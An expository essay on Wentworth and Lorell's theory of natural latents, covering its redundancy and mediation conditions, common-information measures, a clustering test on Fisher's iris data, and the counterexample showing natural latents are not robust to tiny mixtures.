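A redundant latent can also contain too little information to determine a natural latent. An example is the rate at which Alice's die shows a 1 or a 2.

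Wentworth and Lorell apply the one-way result to scientific change. Suppose a theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and has a natural latent over them. If a later theory makes the same predictions about the two parts and accounts for all the dependence between them, its latents determine the old theory's natural latent, even if the later theory describes the world in quite different terms. A scientist who works with natural latents therefore has some assurance that her concepts will survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

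A latent that records more detail can account for more of the dependence between observables, but it is harder to recover from any one of them. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* gives a way to search for a good compromise. Among latents that are functions of the observables and have the same entropy, the one with the largest sum of mutual information with the individual observables has both the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. That leaves only the entropy to choose. If the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator coincide, choosing their common entropy makes both errors zero.

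Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to arrive at natural latents without looking for them. A learner that can pass only a little information from its inputs to its predictions benefits from keeping the smallest mediator. One that must handle faulty inputs benefits from relying on information that every input reveals. Their expectation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Could a weaker condition give the same guarantee?

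If Alice's latent is natural, she knows that any mediating latent Bob could use will determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove in their second theorem that a mediator must be natural to give her this guarantee.

Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and is a function of any mediator Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which is a mediator because someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. So X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent as well. Her latent therefore meets the strong redundancy condition.

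With three features, knowing one is usually not enough to make the other two independent. Knowing any two leaves no dependence, because only one feature is still unknown. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* uses this to show that Alice's latent must meet the weak condition, since Bob could take all the features but one as his latent. With the moths, he could record the appearance of the antennae and body. His record would leave 0.120 bits of uncertainty about the species, so no proof could give a bound below that for these three features.

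The same essay uses the lenient measure of redundancy, which gives a weaker guarantee. Alice could attach the result of a private coin flip to her species label, and the new label would still pass the lenient test, since the features carry no information about the coin. Bob could never work out the flip, so the most he could do is use his latent and some random noise to produce a label that is related to the features in the same way as hers. The guarantee also requires the assumption that the two agents' latents are connected only through the data.

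Both versions of the argument assume that Alice's latent mediates. As a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out, a latent that never varies is a function of anything Bob might use. Alice could be sure of translating it, but it would carry no information.

The necessity argument depends on allowing Bob some very odd latents, such as a concept of a moth's species that just records its antennae and body without summarising them. If we limit him to two clusters, Kruskal's theorem on mixtures already implies that his clusters are the same as Alice's, even if each feature indicates the species with much less than 95% accuracy. The bound of 0.406 bits would then be irrelevant, though the species of an individual moth might still be uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell make the same qualification when they claim necessity only "absent further constraints". Naturality is necessary for a guarantee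 that covers every possible mediator. Two agents who have more in common than their predictions may share concepts that don't meet the naturality conditions.

### When does a natural latent exist?

The theorems don't show that a natural latent exists. For two observables, X₁ and X₂, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observables are independent given that common value. The table below describes an island where the birds' bills and songs meet both conditions.

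| Bill | Trill | Whistle | Rattle | Hoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |

The birds fall into two blocks, and one can tell a bird's block from either its bill or its song. Within a block, the bill and the song are independent. For instance, two-thirds of red-billed birds trill, and so do two-thirds of orange-billed ones. The block label is therefore an exact natural latent.

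A single rattling bird with a red bill would break this, because a red bill would no longer identify the block with certainty. The June 2026 essay *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* explains this fragility using two measures that information theorists introduced in the 1970s.

Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two observers can extract from their separate observations while being certain to agree. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, from the documentation for the software library dit, presents this as a game. Each player sees one of the variables and can't communicate with the others. In every round, all the players must write down the same symbol, and they want its entropy to be as high as possible. On the island, a player who sees the bill and a player who sees the song can both write down the block, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. With the moths,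 spotted and plain wings can both occur with either kind of antennae, so the players can be certain of matching only if they write one fixed symbol every time, which has an entropy of zero.

In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked instead how much information a mediator must carry about two observables to account for all the dependence between them. His measure is used to study tables like the one above. The nonnegative rank of a table of probabilities is the smallest number of clusters that can explain it when the two features must be independent within each cluster. Braun, Jain and colleagues (2016) note in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* that Wyner's measure gives a lower bound on the logarithm of that number.

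The information that two observables share, their mutual information, always lies between these two measures or equals one of them. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

| Pair of observables | Extractable with certainty (Gács–Körner) | Mutual information | Needed to explain the dependence (Wyner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and song of the island's birds | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
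| Two features of the moths | 0 | 0.547 bits | 0.880 bits |
| Two bell-curve measurements with a correlation of 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 bits | 1.585 bits |

Even slight noise makes the three measures differ. If X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is an exact copy, all three equal 1 bit. If a new coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner measure falls to zero. Real features nearly always contain some noise, so an account that required exact natural latents would apply to almost none of them.

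*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* examines how small the errors can be under the lenient measure of redundancy. For any latent over two observables, the two redundancy errors add up to the information that the latent carries about the observables, minus the observables' mutual information, plus the mediation error. The species label carries 0.880 bits about two of a moth's features, which have 0.547 bits of mutual information. The label mediates exactly, so its mediation error is zero and the redundancy errors total 0.333 bits, or 0.167 for each feature. By Wyner's result, no exact mediator of the two features can have a smaller total redundancy error.

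For two bell-curve measurements, such as the lengths of a bird's left and right wings, the error of the best exact mediator grows as the measurements become more alike. It approaches half a bit for each measurement as the correlation approaches 1, but is zero if the measurements are identical. Similarly, if Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the die, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias. This adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are, so the exact bias never becomes fully redundant between them.

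Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error. With a correlation of 0.8, the best compromise keeps the mediation error and both redundancy errors at about 0.16 bits each, and with correlations close to 1, at about 0.21 bits each. These are also lower limits for the strict measure, because the uncertainty left after one observation is at least as large as the part the other observation would remove. An error of this size would be serious for a yes-or-no label but matters less for a latent that carries many bits. Highly correlated measurements can share many bits, for example about 4.5 at a correlation of 0.999.

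The lenient measure is easier to test on data, but only the strict one leads to the theorem's bound. So it would be useful to know that whenever a latent passes the lenient test with small errors, some latent passes the strict test with errors not much larger. *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* claimed a proof of this for two observables, with errors at most about nine times as large. One step of the proof was invalid, and a note added to the paper a year later announces a new proof.

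## What did the test on iris flowers show?

In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell tested their argument on a small set of real measurements. Lorell ran the test, and they published the results in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. The measurements are of irises that the botanist Edgar Anderson studied, and the statistician Ronald Fisher made them famous in a 1936 paper. The data cover 150 flowers, 50 each from the species *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*, and give the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals, the leaf-like parts that enclose the bud. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes a popular copy of the data, lists three wrong values in two setosa flowers, too few to matter here.

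### Two runs on the same flowers

In this test, Alice and Bob are two runs of the same program, a mixture model from the software library scikit-learn. Neither run receives the species names. Each cluster is a bell curve with its own average and spread for each measurement, and the measurements are independent within a cluster (its covariance matrix is diagonal). The runs differ only in their initial guess about the clusters.

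The two cluster labels have entropies of 1.570 and 1.571 bits. Three equally large clusters would give log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so both runs appear to have found three clusters of nearly equal size.

The mediation error is zero because the model assumes independence. For redundancy, Lorell used the lenient measure, which is the information about the label lost when one measurement is missing. To estimate it, he calculated the KL divergence between the cluster probabilities given all four measurements and those given the three without the missing one, and averaged this over many flowers.

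| Measurement left out | Alice's redundancy error (bits) | Bob's redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Sum, as published | 0.168 | 0.246 |

Alice's four errors actually add up to 0.169 bits, presumably because of rounding.

Even with all four measurements, 0.099 bits of uncertainty remain about each label. The uncertainty would be about the same if 135 of the flowers each clearly belonged to one cluster and the other 15 were equally likely to belong to either of two. Adding this to the largest error in each column gives the error for the strict version of the weak redundancy condition. Without the petal width, 0.188 bits of uncertainty remain about Alice's label and 0.276 about Bob's.

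### From the errors to the bounds

We can see how these errors limit the mismatch between the labels by considering someone who knows only Bob's label for a flower and wants to work out Alice's.

1. Her uncertainty has two parts, the part that will remain after she has seen all four measurements and the part that the measurements will remove. The first is at most 0.099 bits.
2. She looks at the measurements one at a time. Bob's label makes them independent, so each one removes at most as much uncertainty as it would if she had already seen the other three.
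3. That amount is at most the measurement's redundancy error, so the four measurements together remove at most 0.168 bits.

The total is 0.267 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's bound also includes the 0.099 bits of uncertainty about Bob's label, which brings it to 0.366 bits. The steps above work without that term as long as the two labels are connected only through the flower's measurements.

| | Published bound | Bound from the steps above | Measured |
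|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about Alice's label given Bob's | 0.366 bits | 0.267 bits | 0.222 bits |
| Uncertainty about Bob's label given Alice's | 0.444 bits | 0.345 bits | 0.222 bits |

The measured values are below both sets of bounds. They count as one result rather than two, because each is the entropy of one label minus the information the labels share, and the two entropies are almost equal.

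If the labels were unrelated, about 1.57 bits of uncertainty would remain, so Bob's label removes 86% of the uncertainty about Alice's. If Alice and Bob agree completely about one cluster and mix up the other two equally often in both directions, 0.222 bits corresponds to different labels for about 6% of the flowers in those two clusters. That is 4% of all the flowers, or about 6 of the 150.

### How did they compare the labels?

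Wentworth and Lorell write only that they estimated the 0.222 bits by "averaging over the data", which could describe at least two procedures with quite different implications.

Each agent may have assigned every flower to its most probable cluster, in which case the two models do sort about six flowers differently. But the bounds wouldn't cover these assignments, because they apply to a label that remains slightly uncertain even when all four measurements are known. The measurements fully determine a flower's most probable cluster, and they needn't be independent among the flowers that share it.

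Alternatively, each agent might have drawn a cluster at random using its model's probabilities, or Lorell might have calculated the average result of such draws. The bounds do apply to these labels, but independent draws alone leave at least 0.099 bits of uncertainty, because even someone who knew Bob's label and all four measurements couldn't predict Alice's draw any better.

The random draws could account for the whole 0.222 bits. Suppose that Bob's model is an exact copy of Alice's, that the three clusters are equally large, and that the only uncertainty is between two of them. If the 0.099 bits come from flowers that are equally likely to belong to either cluster, independent draws leave 0.25 bits of uncertainty about one label given the other. If they come from flowers with a 90% chance of belonging to one cluster and a 10% chance of belonging to the other, the draws leave 0.21 bits.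 The measured value lies between these two figures.

So the runs may have found practically the same clusters from different starting points, and the test may have effectively compared a model with itself. The labels' entropies match almost exactly, which fits this explanation. The redundancy errors for petal width fit it less well, because Bob's is twice as large as Alice's, though some of that difference could come from sampling. Comparing Alice's model with itself in the same way would be a simple check, because it would show how much uncertainty remains when the models are identical.

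### Did Alice and Bob make the same predictions?

Wentworth and Lorell didn't measure whether the two runs met the theorem's requirement of predictive agreement. They acknowledge this and explain that they don't yet know how to make the bound account for errors in predictive agreement. So the theorem didn't guarantee that the measured value would be below the bounds.

Alice and Bob are so similar that if their predictions agreed exactly, Allman and colleagues' results would already imply, barring rare exceptions, that their clusters were the same, which would make the theorem almost unnecessary. If their clusters differ at all, their predictions also differ, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

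The theorem is more useful when the agents have different kinds of latents, for example if Bob divides the flowers into six clusters and Alice into three. It would then predict that Bob's label determines Alice's but not necessarily the reverse. Nobody has published such a test on the irises.

Runs can also agree with each other without matching the world. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call consistency across runs "statistical identifiability" and a match with some unobserved truth "structural identifiability". The iris test concerns only consistency. Wentworth and Lorell could easily have compared the clusters with the three species, since the data include each flower's species, but they don't report doing so. A mismatch wouldn't have refuted their claim, which is about whether two agents match each other.

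### Are the measurements really independent?

Within a species, large flowers tend to be large in several ways at once. *Normal-Theory Discriminant Analysis of Iris Data*, a worked example from the manual for the statistical software SAS, gives the variances and covariances for each species. In setosa, sepal length has a variance of 12.42 mm², sepal width has a variance of 14.37 mm², and their covariance is 9.92 mm². The correlation is therefore

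9.92 / √(12.42 × 14.37) ≈ 0.743.

A setosa flower's sepal measurements are much less closely related to its petal measurements. Petal length has a correlation of 0.27 with sepal length and 0.18 with sepal width. In versicolor, petal length and width have a correlation of 0.79.

If the measurements follow a bell curve, we can convert these correlations into bits. *Gaussian Natural Latents* recommends bell curves as a setting for the theory because the mediation and redundancy errors then depend only on the covariances. Two measurements with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information, which is 0.58 bits for setosa sepals and 0.71 bits for versicolor petals.

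If the label were simply the species, the average mediation error would be at least (0.58 + 0.71 + 0) / 3 = 0.43 bits, even if virginica's measurements were completely independent. This is larger than the sum of either agent's four redundancy errors. In the derivation above, dependence within Bob's clusters adds to the amount that the measurements can remove, so an error of this size would raise the bound from 0.267 to about 0.70 bits or more, nearly half of the label's entropy.

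Wentworth and Lorell could use zero because the theorem requires independence only under each agent's own model. But an agent who wrongly assumes independence makes worse predictions about real flowers. If Alice learns that a setosa flower has unusually long sepals, she won't expect them to be wide as well. Bob makes the same mistake, so it doesn't affect their agreement. If either of them met an agent who had noticed the correlation, the two agents' predictions would differ and the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

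### Would another learner find the same clusters?

A learner that allows for correlations may not even find three clusters. The R package mclust fits mixtures of bell curves with many kinds of covariance and, as mclust's *Model-Based Clustering* explains, tries from one to nine clusters by default. It chooses among them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a good fit and deducts points for every adjustable number in the model. mclust's *BIC for Model-Based Clustering* gives these scores for the irises, where a higher (less negative) score is better:

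| Covariance | Two clusters | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters share a shape but differ in size and direction | −561.7 | −562.6 |
| Unrestricted | −574.0 | −580.8 |

Two clusters score best in both rows. The difference is negligible in the first row, equivalent to odds of about 1.5 to 1, but in the second it is equivalent to roughly 30 to 1. These models take the top three places, so every model of the kind Alice and Bob used, with independent measurements in each cluster, scores below −574.0.

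Setosa is easy to separate from the other two species, which overlap, so the two clusters are presumably setosa and everything else. Suppose Carol is a learner who uses them. If Alice's clusters roughly match the species, she can easily work out Carol's label from her own. But Carol's label leaves about 0.67 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, because it doesn't distinguish between two of Alice's clusters, which together hold two-thirds of the flowers. That is three times the mismatch that Lorell measured between Alice and Bob.

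This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Carol's label isn't a mediator. Within her larger cluster, knowing a flower's petal length makes its petal width much easier to predict. Still, Carol is a sensible learner whose model describes the flowers better than Alice's, and the word she would use for her larger cluster has no equivalent among Alice's three labels.

The preference for two clusters is also partly due to the small sample. With unrestricted covariances, a third cluster needs 15 more numbers: four averages, ten variances and covariances, and the cluster's share of the flowers. BIC deducts ln 150 ≈ 5.01 points for each, or 75.2 in all. The third cluster improved the fit by 68.3 points, so it fell short by 6.8. With 300 flowers in the same pattern, the improvement would double to about 137 points but the deduction would grow only to 86, so BIC would clearly favor three clusters.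 Carol and Alice might therefore agree on the number of clusters if both saw more flowers.

Université Côte d'Azur's *Gaussian mixture models* gives a similar result after rescaling the four measurements to a common spread. It uses another criterion, ICL, which also penalises overlapping clusters. Two unrestricted clusters score better (−790.7) than three (−800.7). When the user imposes three clusters, they match the species closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.90. (The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for chance matches.) The measurements therefore contain strong evidence of three groups, but a learner that has to choose the number itself may not use that evidence.

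Agreeing on three clusters isn't enough either. An exercise from Durham University uses hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of nested groups, and cuts the tree where it has three branches:

| Species | First cluster | Second cluster | Third cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| Versicolor | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| Virginica | 0 | 2 | 48 |

The method puts more than half of the versicolor flowers with the virginica flowers. Someone who knows a flower's cluster still has about 0.60 bits of uncertainty about its species. Alice and Bob therefore match each other much better than an agent who used this method would match an agent whose clusters followed the species.

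### Why the 2025 conditions are harder to meet

Sepal width has the smallest redundancy errors in the iris test, 0.011 and 0.004 bits, but this could be because it carries little information about the label. Leaving out an uninformative measurement loses nothing, so such a measurement easily passes the lenient test.

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper relies mainly on the strong form of redundancy, which requires each measurement to reveal the label on its own. Under that condition, an uninformative measurement is a serious problem. *Iris Plants Database*, the description that accompanies a copy of the data, lists each measurement's correlation with the species:

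| Measurement | Correlation with species | Variance in species explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.78 | 61% |
| Sepal width | −0.42 | 18% |
| Petal length | 0.95 | 90% |
| Petal width | 0.96 | 91% |

These correlations are a crude guide because they treat the three species as equally spaced steps on a scale, but sepal width is clearly poor at separating the species. If Alice's clusters resemble the species, someone who sees only the sepal width often won't be able to tell which cluster a flower belongs to, and Alice's label will fail the strong condition by a wide margin.

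One possible fix is to ignore the sepals. *calculating natural latents via resampling* points out that strong redundancy over two or three variables is enough to show that two agents' latents match. Petal length and petal width are the obvious choice because each is closely related to the species. But their correlation within versicolor is 0.79, and that species alone would add 0.71 / 3 ≈ 0.24 bits to the average mediation error. Choosing measurements that reveal the label more reliably therefore makes the independence condition harder to satisfy.

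Petal length and sepal width might be closer to independent within each species, but sepal width would again be a poor guide to the label. With only four measurements per flower, there are few other combinations to try. A dataset with dozens of measurements from different parts of the plant would be more likely to meet the theorem's conditions, because one could divide them into two large groups, each of which identifies the cluster reliably.

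### What would a more demanding test look like?

The test could be repeated on data without clusters, by drawing 150 artificial flowers from a single bell curve with the same averages and correlations as the irises and fitting three clusters to them twice. Sepal length, petal length and petal width increase together from one species to the next, so the artificial flowers would form one long, tilted cloud. A cluster with independent measurements can't tilt, so the program would probably place its three clusters in a row along the cloud. Two runs might well put them in the same places. It might still be possible to infer the label without one of the measurements, because the others would show roughly where a flower lies along the row. If the mismatch were close to 0.222 bits here too, the agreement between Alice and Bob would be no evidence that irises come in three clusters.

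Shuffling each column of the real data separately would provide a second comparison. This keeps the range of petal widths, for instance, but removes their connection to the other measurements. Three clusters fitted to the shuffled data would divide the flowers by whichever measurements happened to be useful, and leaving one of those out should lose a lot of information about the label. So the redundancy errors should be much larger than in the real data. If they weren't, the errors would be a poor test of naturality.

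The scikit-learn guide *Unsupervised learning* warns in its k-means example on the irises that clusters can depend on the starting point, so a single pair of runs can't show how often two agents agree. A hundred runs would give 4,950 pairs, enough to show whether most pairs match or whether the agents fall into several groups, each with its own clusters.

One could measure how closely Alice's and Bob's predictions agree by drawing many flowers from her model to estimate the KL divergence between the two models, then drawing flowers from his to estimate it in the other direction. Plotting these divergences against the mismatch between labels for thousands of pairs of agents would show whether agents who predict alike also have similar clusters, even without a theorem that covers unequal predictions.

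Independence should be checked on flowers that neither agent has seen. One could fit the models to some of the flowers, sort the rest into clusters, and measure how strongly their features depend on one another within each cluster. Small samples show some dependence by chance, so the right comparison is with the same flowers after shuffling each measurement among the flowers in its cluster. This part of the test would need a larger dataset, because Alice's model has 26 adjustable numbers and holding back half of the irises would leave only 75 flowers to estimate them from.

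A stronger test should use agents that differ in more than their starting points. For example, it might give Bob different flowers from the same meadow, six clusters instead of three, or a model that allows correlations.

Bob could also describe the petals by their area (length times width) and their proportions (length divided by width). Anyone can convert these two numbers back into length and width, so he could still make exactly the same predictions as Alice. But length and width might be independent within a cluster when area and proportions are not, so a label that is natural for one agent might not be natural for the other.

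## How much of the guarantee survives approximation?

In the flower test, three conditions held only approximately. Each label became less certain when one measurement was missing, the two runs' predictions may have differed, and even all four measurements left some doubt about the label. Errors in the naturality conditions have a limited effect on the guarantee, but errors in predictive agreement can have an unlimited effect, at least if agreement is measured with KL divergence. For labels that the data don't fully determine, Wentworth and Lorell relied on a conjecture whose first proof failed.

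### Errors in the naturality conditions

Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their theorem is robust to errors in the naturality conditions. They assume that the two agents have already converged on the same predictions. The errors in the conditions add up in the theorem's bound, so halving all of them halves the bound.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" to mean that little conditional entropy remains. It leaves open whether the best guess would then usually be right. A standard inequality shows that it would, since the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is right at least 95% of the time.

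The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a variable is blank 99.9% of the time and otherwise contains a random string of a million bits. Someone who always guesses "blank" is right 99.9% of the time, but the variable has an entropy of about 1,000 bits. A rare event can dominate an average measured in bits, which is how the guarantee fails when predictions differ.

### The tiny mixtures counterexample

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that two agents whose predictions are close in KL divergence have natural latents with nearly the same content. In June 2024 they showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that this is false.

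In one example, a channel carries a message of one million random bits. The observables are the message sent and the message received. If the channel works, the two are identical. If it is broken, the received message consists of random bits unrelated to the message sent. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and gives a probability of 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob is equally sure that it is broken.

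The KL divergence depends on how surprised each agent would be by what the other expects. Alice expects identical messages, and Bob gives any particular identical pair about 2^−50 times the probability that she does. Bob expects different messages, and Alice gives any particular pair of those about 2^−50 times the probability that he does. The divergence is therefore about 50 bits in both directions.

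Alice's latent is the sent message. It mediates exactly, because someone who knows what was sent can't learn more about it from what arrived. It is also almost perfectly redundant, because the received message reveals it unless the channel is broken. That possibility leaves an average uncertainty of 1,000,000 × 2^−50 bits, or about 0.9 billionths of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant, which is equivalent to having no latent. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is also about 0.9 billionths of a bit, because there is a tiny chance that the channel works.

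So each agent has a latent that is natural to within a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information and Bob's contains none. Longer messages make the mismatch worse:

| Length of message | Probability given to the other possibility | KL divergence | Largest naturality error | Difference between latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 2^−20 | 20 bits | 0.001 bits | 1,000 bits |
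| 1 million bits | 2^−50 | 50 bits | 0.9 billionths of a bit | 1 million bits |
| 1 trillion bits | 2^−80 | 80 bits | 0.8 trillionths of a bit | 1 trillion bits |

The original theorem still holds, because it measures both agents' errors under a single set of predictions. Bob's latent leaves almost nothing unexplained under his own predictions, but it has a mediation error of a million bits under Alice's.

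### Do such agents live in different worlds?

Several readers of the essay doubted that the result was a problem. One wrote that Alice and Bob, who hold opposite views on a question of fact, "legitimately live in very epistemically different worlds". The same reader pointed out that a short paper can report an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. Neuroscientists who read it may then describe the brain in quite different terms, although the paper contains very few bits compared with a brain. Another reader compared such abrupt shifts to phase changes in physics, and would worry only if they were common.

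Alice and Bob also probably couldn't stay in this position if they both watched the channel. If the first 100 bits of a message arrived correctly, Bob's odds on the channel working would go from 2^50 to 1 against to 2^50 to 1 in favour.

But 50 bits can be a small disagreement. Two language models whose predictions diverge by 0.01 bits per word are 50 bits apart after 5,000 words. A change to the example also makes the divergence much smaller. Suppose Alice gives the channel a one in a thousand chance of working and Bob gives it one in a billion. Both now expect noise, and the divergence is below 0.02 bits in either direction. Bob can still do without a latent, with a mediation error of 0.001 bits. Alice can use a latent that records the message if it arrives intact and the word "garbled" if it doesn't. This latent has a redundancy error of 0.011 bits, because someone who sees only one end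 can't be certain whether the channel worked. According to Alice's predictions, her latent carries about 1,000 bits on average, and Bob's carries none.

Alice and Bob disagree only about how rare a rare event is. If we translate Bob's unchanging latent as "garbled", Alice expects it to match hers 99.9% of the time. The translation would be excellent for everyday purposes, but it would fail in exactly the cases where the channel works. How serious that is depends on how much one cares about those cases.

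KL divergence may be the wrong way to measure agreement. The reader who raised the example of the brain suggested counting two agents' predictions as close if the same ways of acting would succeed in both worlds they describe. Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give up KL divergence because they want to connect their theory to thermodynamics, which uses the same mathematics.

A much stricter standard of agreement does restore a bound. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's probabilities for every possible outcome are within 1% of each other. For any latent that depends on the observables by a fixed rule, the redundancy errors under Alice's predictions are then at most 1.01 times those under Bob's, and the mediation error is at most 1.01 times as large plus about 0.03 bits. A latent with small naturality errors under one agent's predictions therefore also has small errors under the other's, and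 the original theorem applies. But an outcome is a complete set of observations, such as an entire picture, and few learners would agree that closely about every picture, including those they never expect to see.

### Does this happen in trained networks?

Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Their models represent each input and each possible label as a vector, and give a label more probability the better its vector lines up with the input's. Many image classifiers and language models make predictions this way. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two such models can be tiny while their representations remain so dissimilar that no linear transformation brings one model's vectors close to the other's.

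For example, suppose a model places ten labels at equal intervals around a circle of radius 10 and gives each picture the same vector as its correct label. Under the usual formula for turning such vectors into probabilities, the wrong labels get a combined probability of about one in 100 million. A second model that places the labels around the circle in a shuffled order gives the correct label the same probability, and the divergence between the two models is less than three millionths of a bit. But a linear transformation can only preserve or reverse the order of points around a circle, so it can't turn one arrangement into the other.

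The cause is much the same as in the channel example. The two models disagree about which wrong labels are least unlikely, but KL divergence gives little weight to labels that are almost impossible. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that models could fit the data almost equally well and still have dissimilar representations. They then defined another distance between distributions, and being close by this measure does imply having similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

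This is indirect evidence about natural latents, because similarity up to a linear transformation is a different standard from equivalence. In the circle example, the two models assign almost every picture to the same class, so their class labels are equivalent, but they differ in which classes lie next to each other. The experiments show that good predictions leave much of a network's internal geometry undetermined, but they don't show that networks with similar predictions have different cluster labels.

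### Choosing a latent that both agents can use

In the channel example, Alice and Bob could avoid the mismatch by both using the latent that records either the intact message or "garbled". With the original probabilities of 2^−50, this latent is natural for both of them to within a ten-trillionth of a bit, which is better than either of their own latents. They would then share a concept and disagree only about how often it takes each value.

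But the naturality conditions don't force them to choose it. Alice expects her own latent to match the shared one in all but one case in a quadrillion, so switching would improve her errors by less than a billionth of a bit. One reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggested that realistic agents would do something similar anyway. People who have two incompatible theories of a system usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which theory is right, rather than blending the two into one set.

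Wentworth and Lorell proposed a more general repair, which they call resampling. It builds a latent directly from an agent's predictions:

1. Hide one observable and draw a new value for it from its distribution given all the others.
2. Do the same for each of the other observables, always starting from the original data.
3. Use the collection of new values as the latent.

They call the result "competitively optimal", meaning its errors are not much worse than those of the best latent available. In Alice's case, the new values are almost always copies of the message, while in Bob's they are almost always fresh random bits, which carry no information about either message.

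The two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But Wentworth and Lorell found that Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any value of the latent implies about the messages. If Bob's latent happened to contain a copy of the message, he would interpret it much as Alice does.

In July 2024 they added a bound for the general case. It compares the latents that the two agents would draw from the same data. If P and Q are their predictions for n observables, and P₋ᵢ and Q₋ᵢ are the predictions with observable i left out, the average divergence between the two draws is

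Σᵢ [D(P‖Q) − D(P₋ᵢ‖Q₋ᵢ)] ≤ n × D(P‖Q),

where D is the KL divergence. In the channel example, each message looks completely random by itself to both agents, so the subtracted terms are zero and the total is 2 × 50 = 100 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell call the bound "mediocre" because it grows with the number of observables. Two agents who are 1 bit apart over 1,000 observables get a bound of 1,000 bits. If they divide the observables into two groups and resample each group as a whole, the bound falls to 2 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect most uses of the theory can manage with a few variables at a time. A more basic limitation is that the bound covers how the agents produce their latents. It doesn't establish that either agent could work out the other's latent, which was the original guarantee.

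They also considered an approach in which each agent looks for latents that are natural under the true distribution of the environment. The agents' predictions would then not need to match exactly. But neither agent can observe the true distribution, so someone would still have to show how errors in estimating it affect the latents.

### Does a noisy latent contain a definite one?

Resampled latents contain random draws, so the observables don't fully determine them. They may pass the lenient test of redundancy but fail the strict one, which the theorem's guarantee requires. Wentworth and Lorell conjecture that whenever a good lenient latent exists, a nearly as good strict one also exists, which would close this gap.

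If this is true, agents with noisy concepts still have something definite in common. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions and each has a noisy natural latent. Both latents mediate, so each determines the strict latent, apart from a small error. Alice and Bob could then communicate about the strict latent and ignore whatever else their own latents contain.

When the lenient conditions hold exactly, the conjecture is easy to prove. The observables must then fall into separate blocks, like the island's birds, and the block label is the strict latent. Anything else in the noisy latent is random. Small errors make the problem much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for a solution in April 2025, and in August they announced a proof of their own for two observables, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".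 It had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a new draw from its distribution given one of the two observables. That observable alone now accounts for everything the latent says about the other.
2. Adjust the new latent until no error can shrink without another growing.
3. Merge the values of the latent that lead to the same predictions. What remains is a function of the observables.

The first step relied on a lemma that such a draw can increase the errors only by a modest factor. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw while trying to improve the proof's numerical bound, and with Lorell's help they constructed cases in which the errors grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a weaker lemma about repeated draws, but it didn't repair the proof.

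The conjecture still looked plausible. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported a long numerical search in which the total error of the best strict latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best lenient one. They came close to proving that this is the maximum for two yes-or-no observables whose answers are all equally common. The search worked less well for three-valued observables, where it often got stuck on poor solutions, but the largest reliable ratios were about 1.79.

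Two features of the moths, such as wings and antennae, are close to their worst case. Here are the total errors, counting mediation and both redundancy conditions:

| Latent | Test of redundancy | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Lenient | 0.333 bits |
| Species, with some extra noise | Lenient | 0.265 bits |
| A label that never varies | Strict | 0.547 bits |
| Whether the wings are spotted | Strict | 0.453 bits |

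The extra noise makes the label contradict a pair of matching features 4% of the time instead of 0.3%. The best strict latent has an error 1.7 times as large and is a copy of one feature. A biologist who hoped to recover the moths' species from these two features would instead get "has spotted wings". So the definite concept that the conjecture guarantees may be less interesting than the noisy one.

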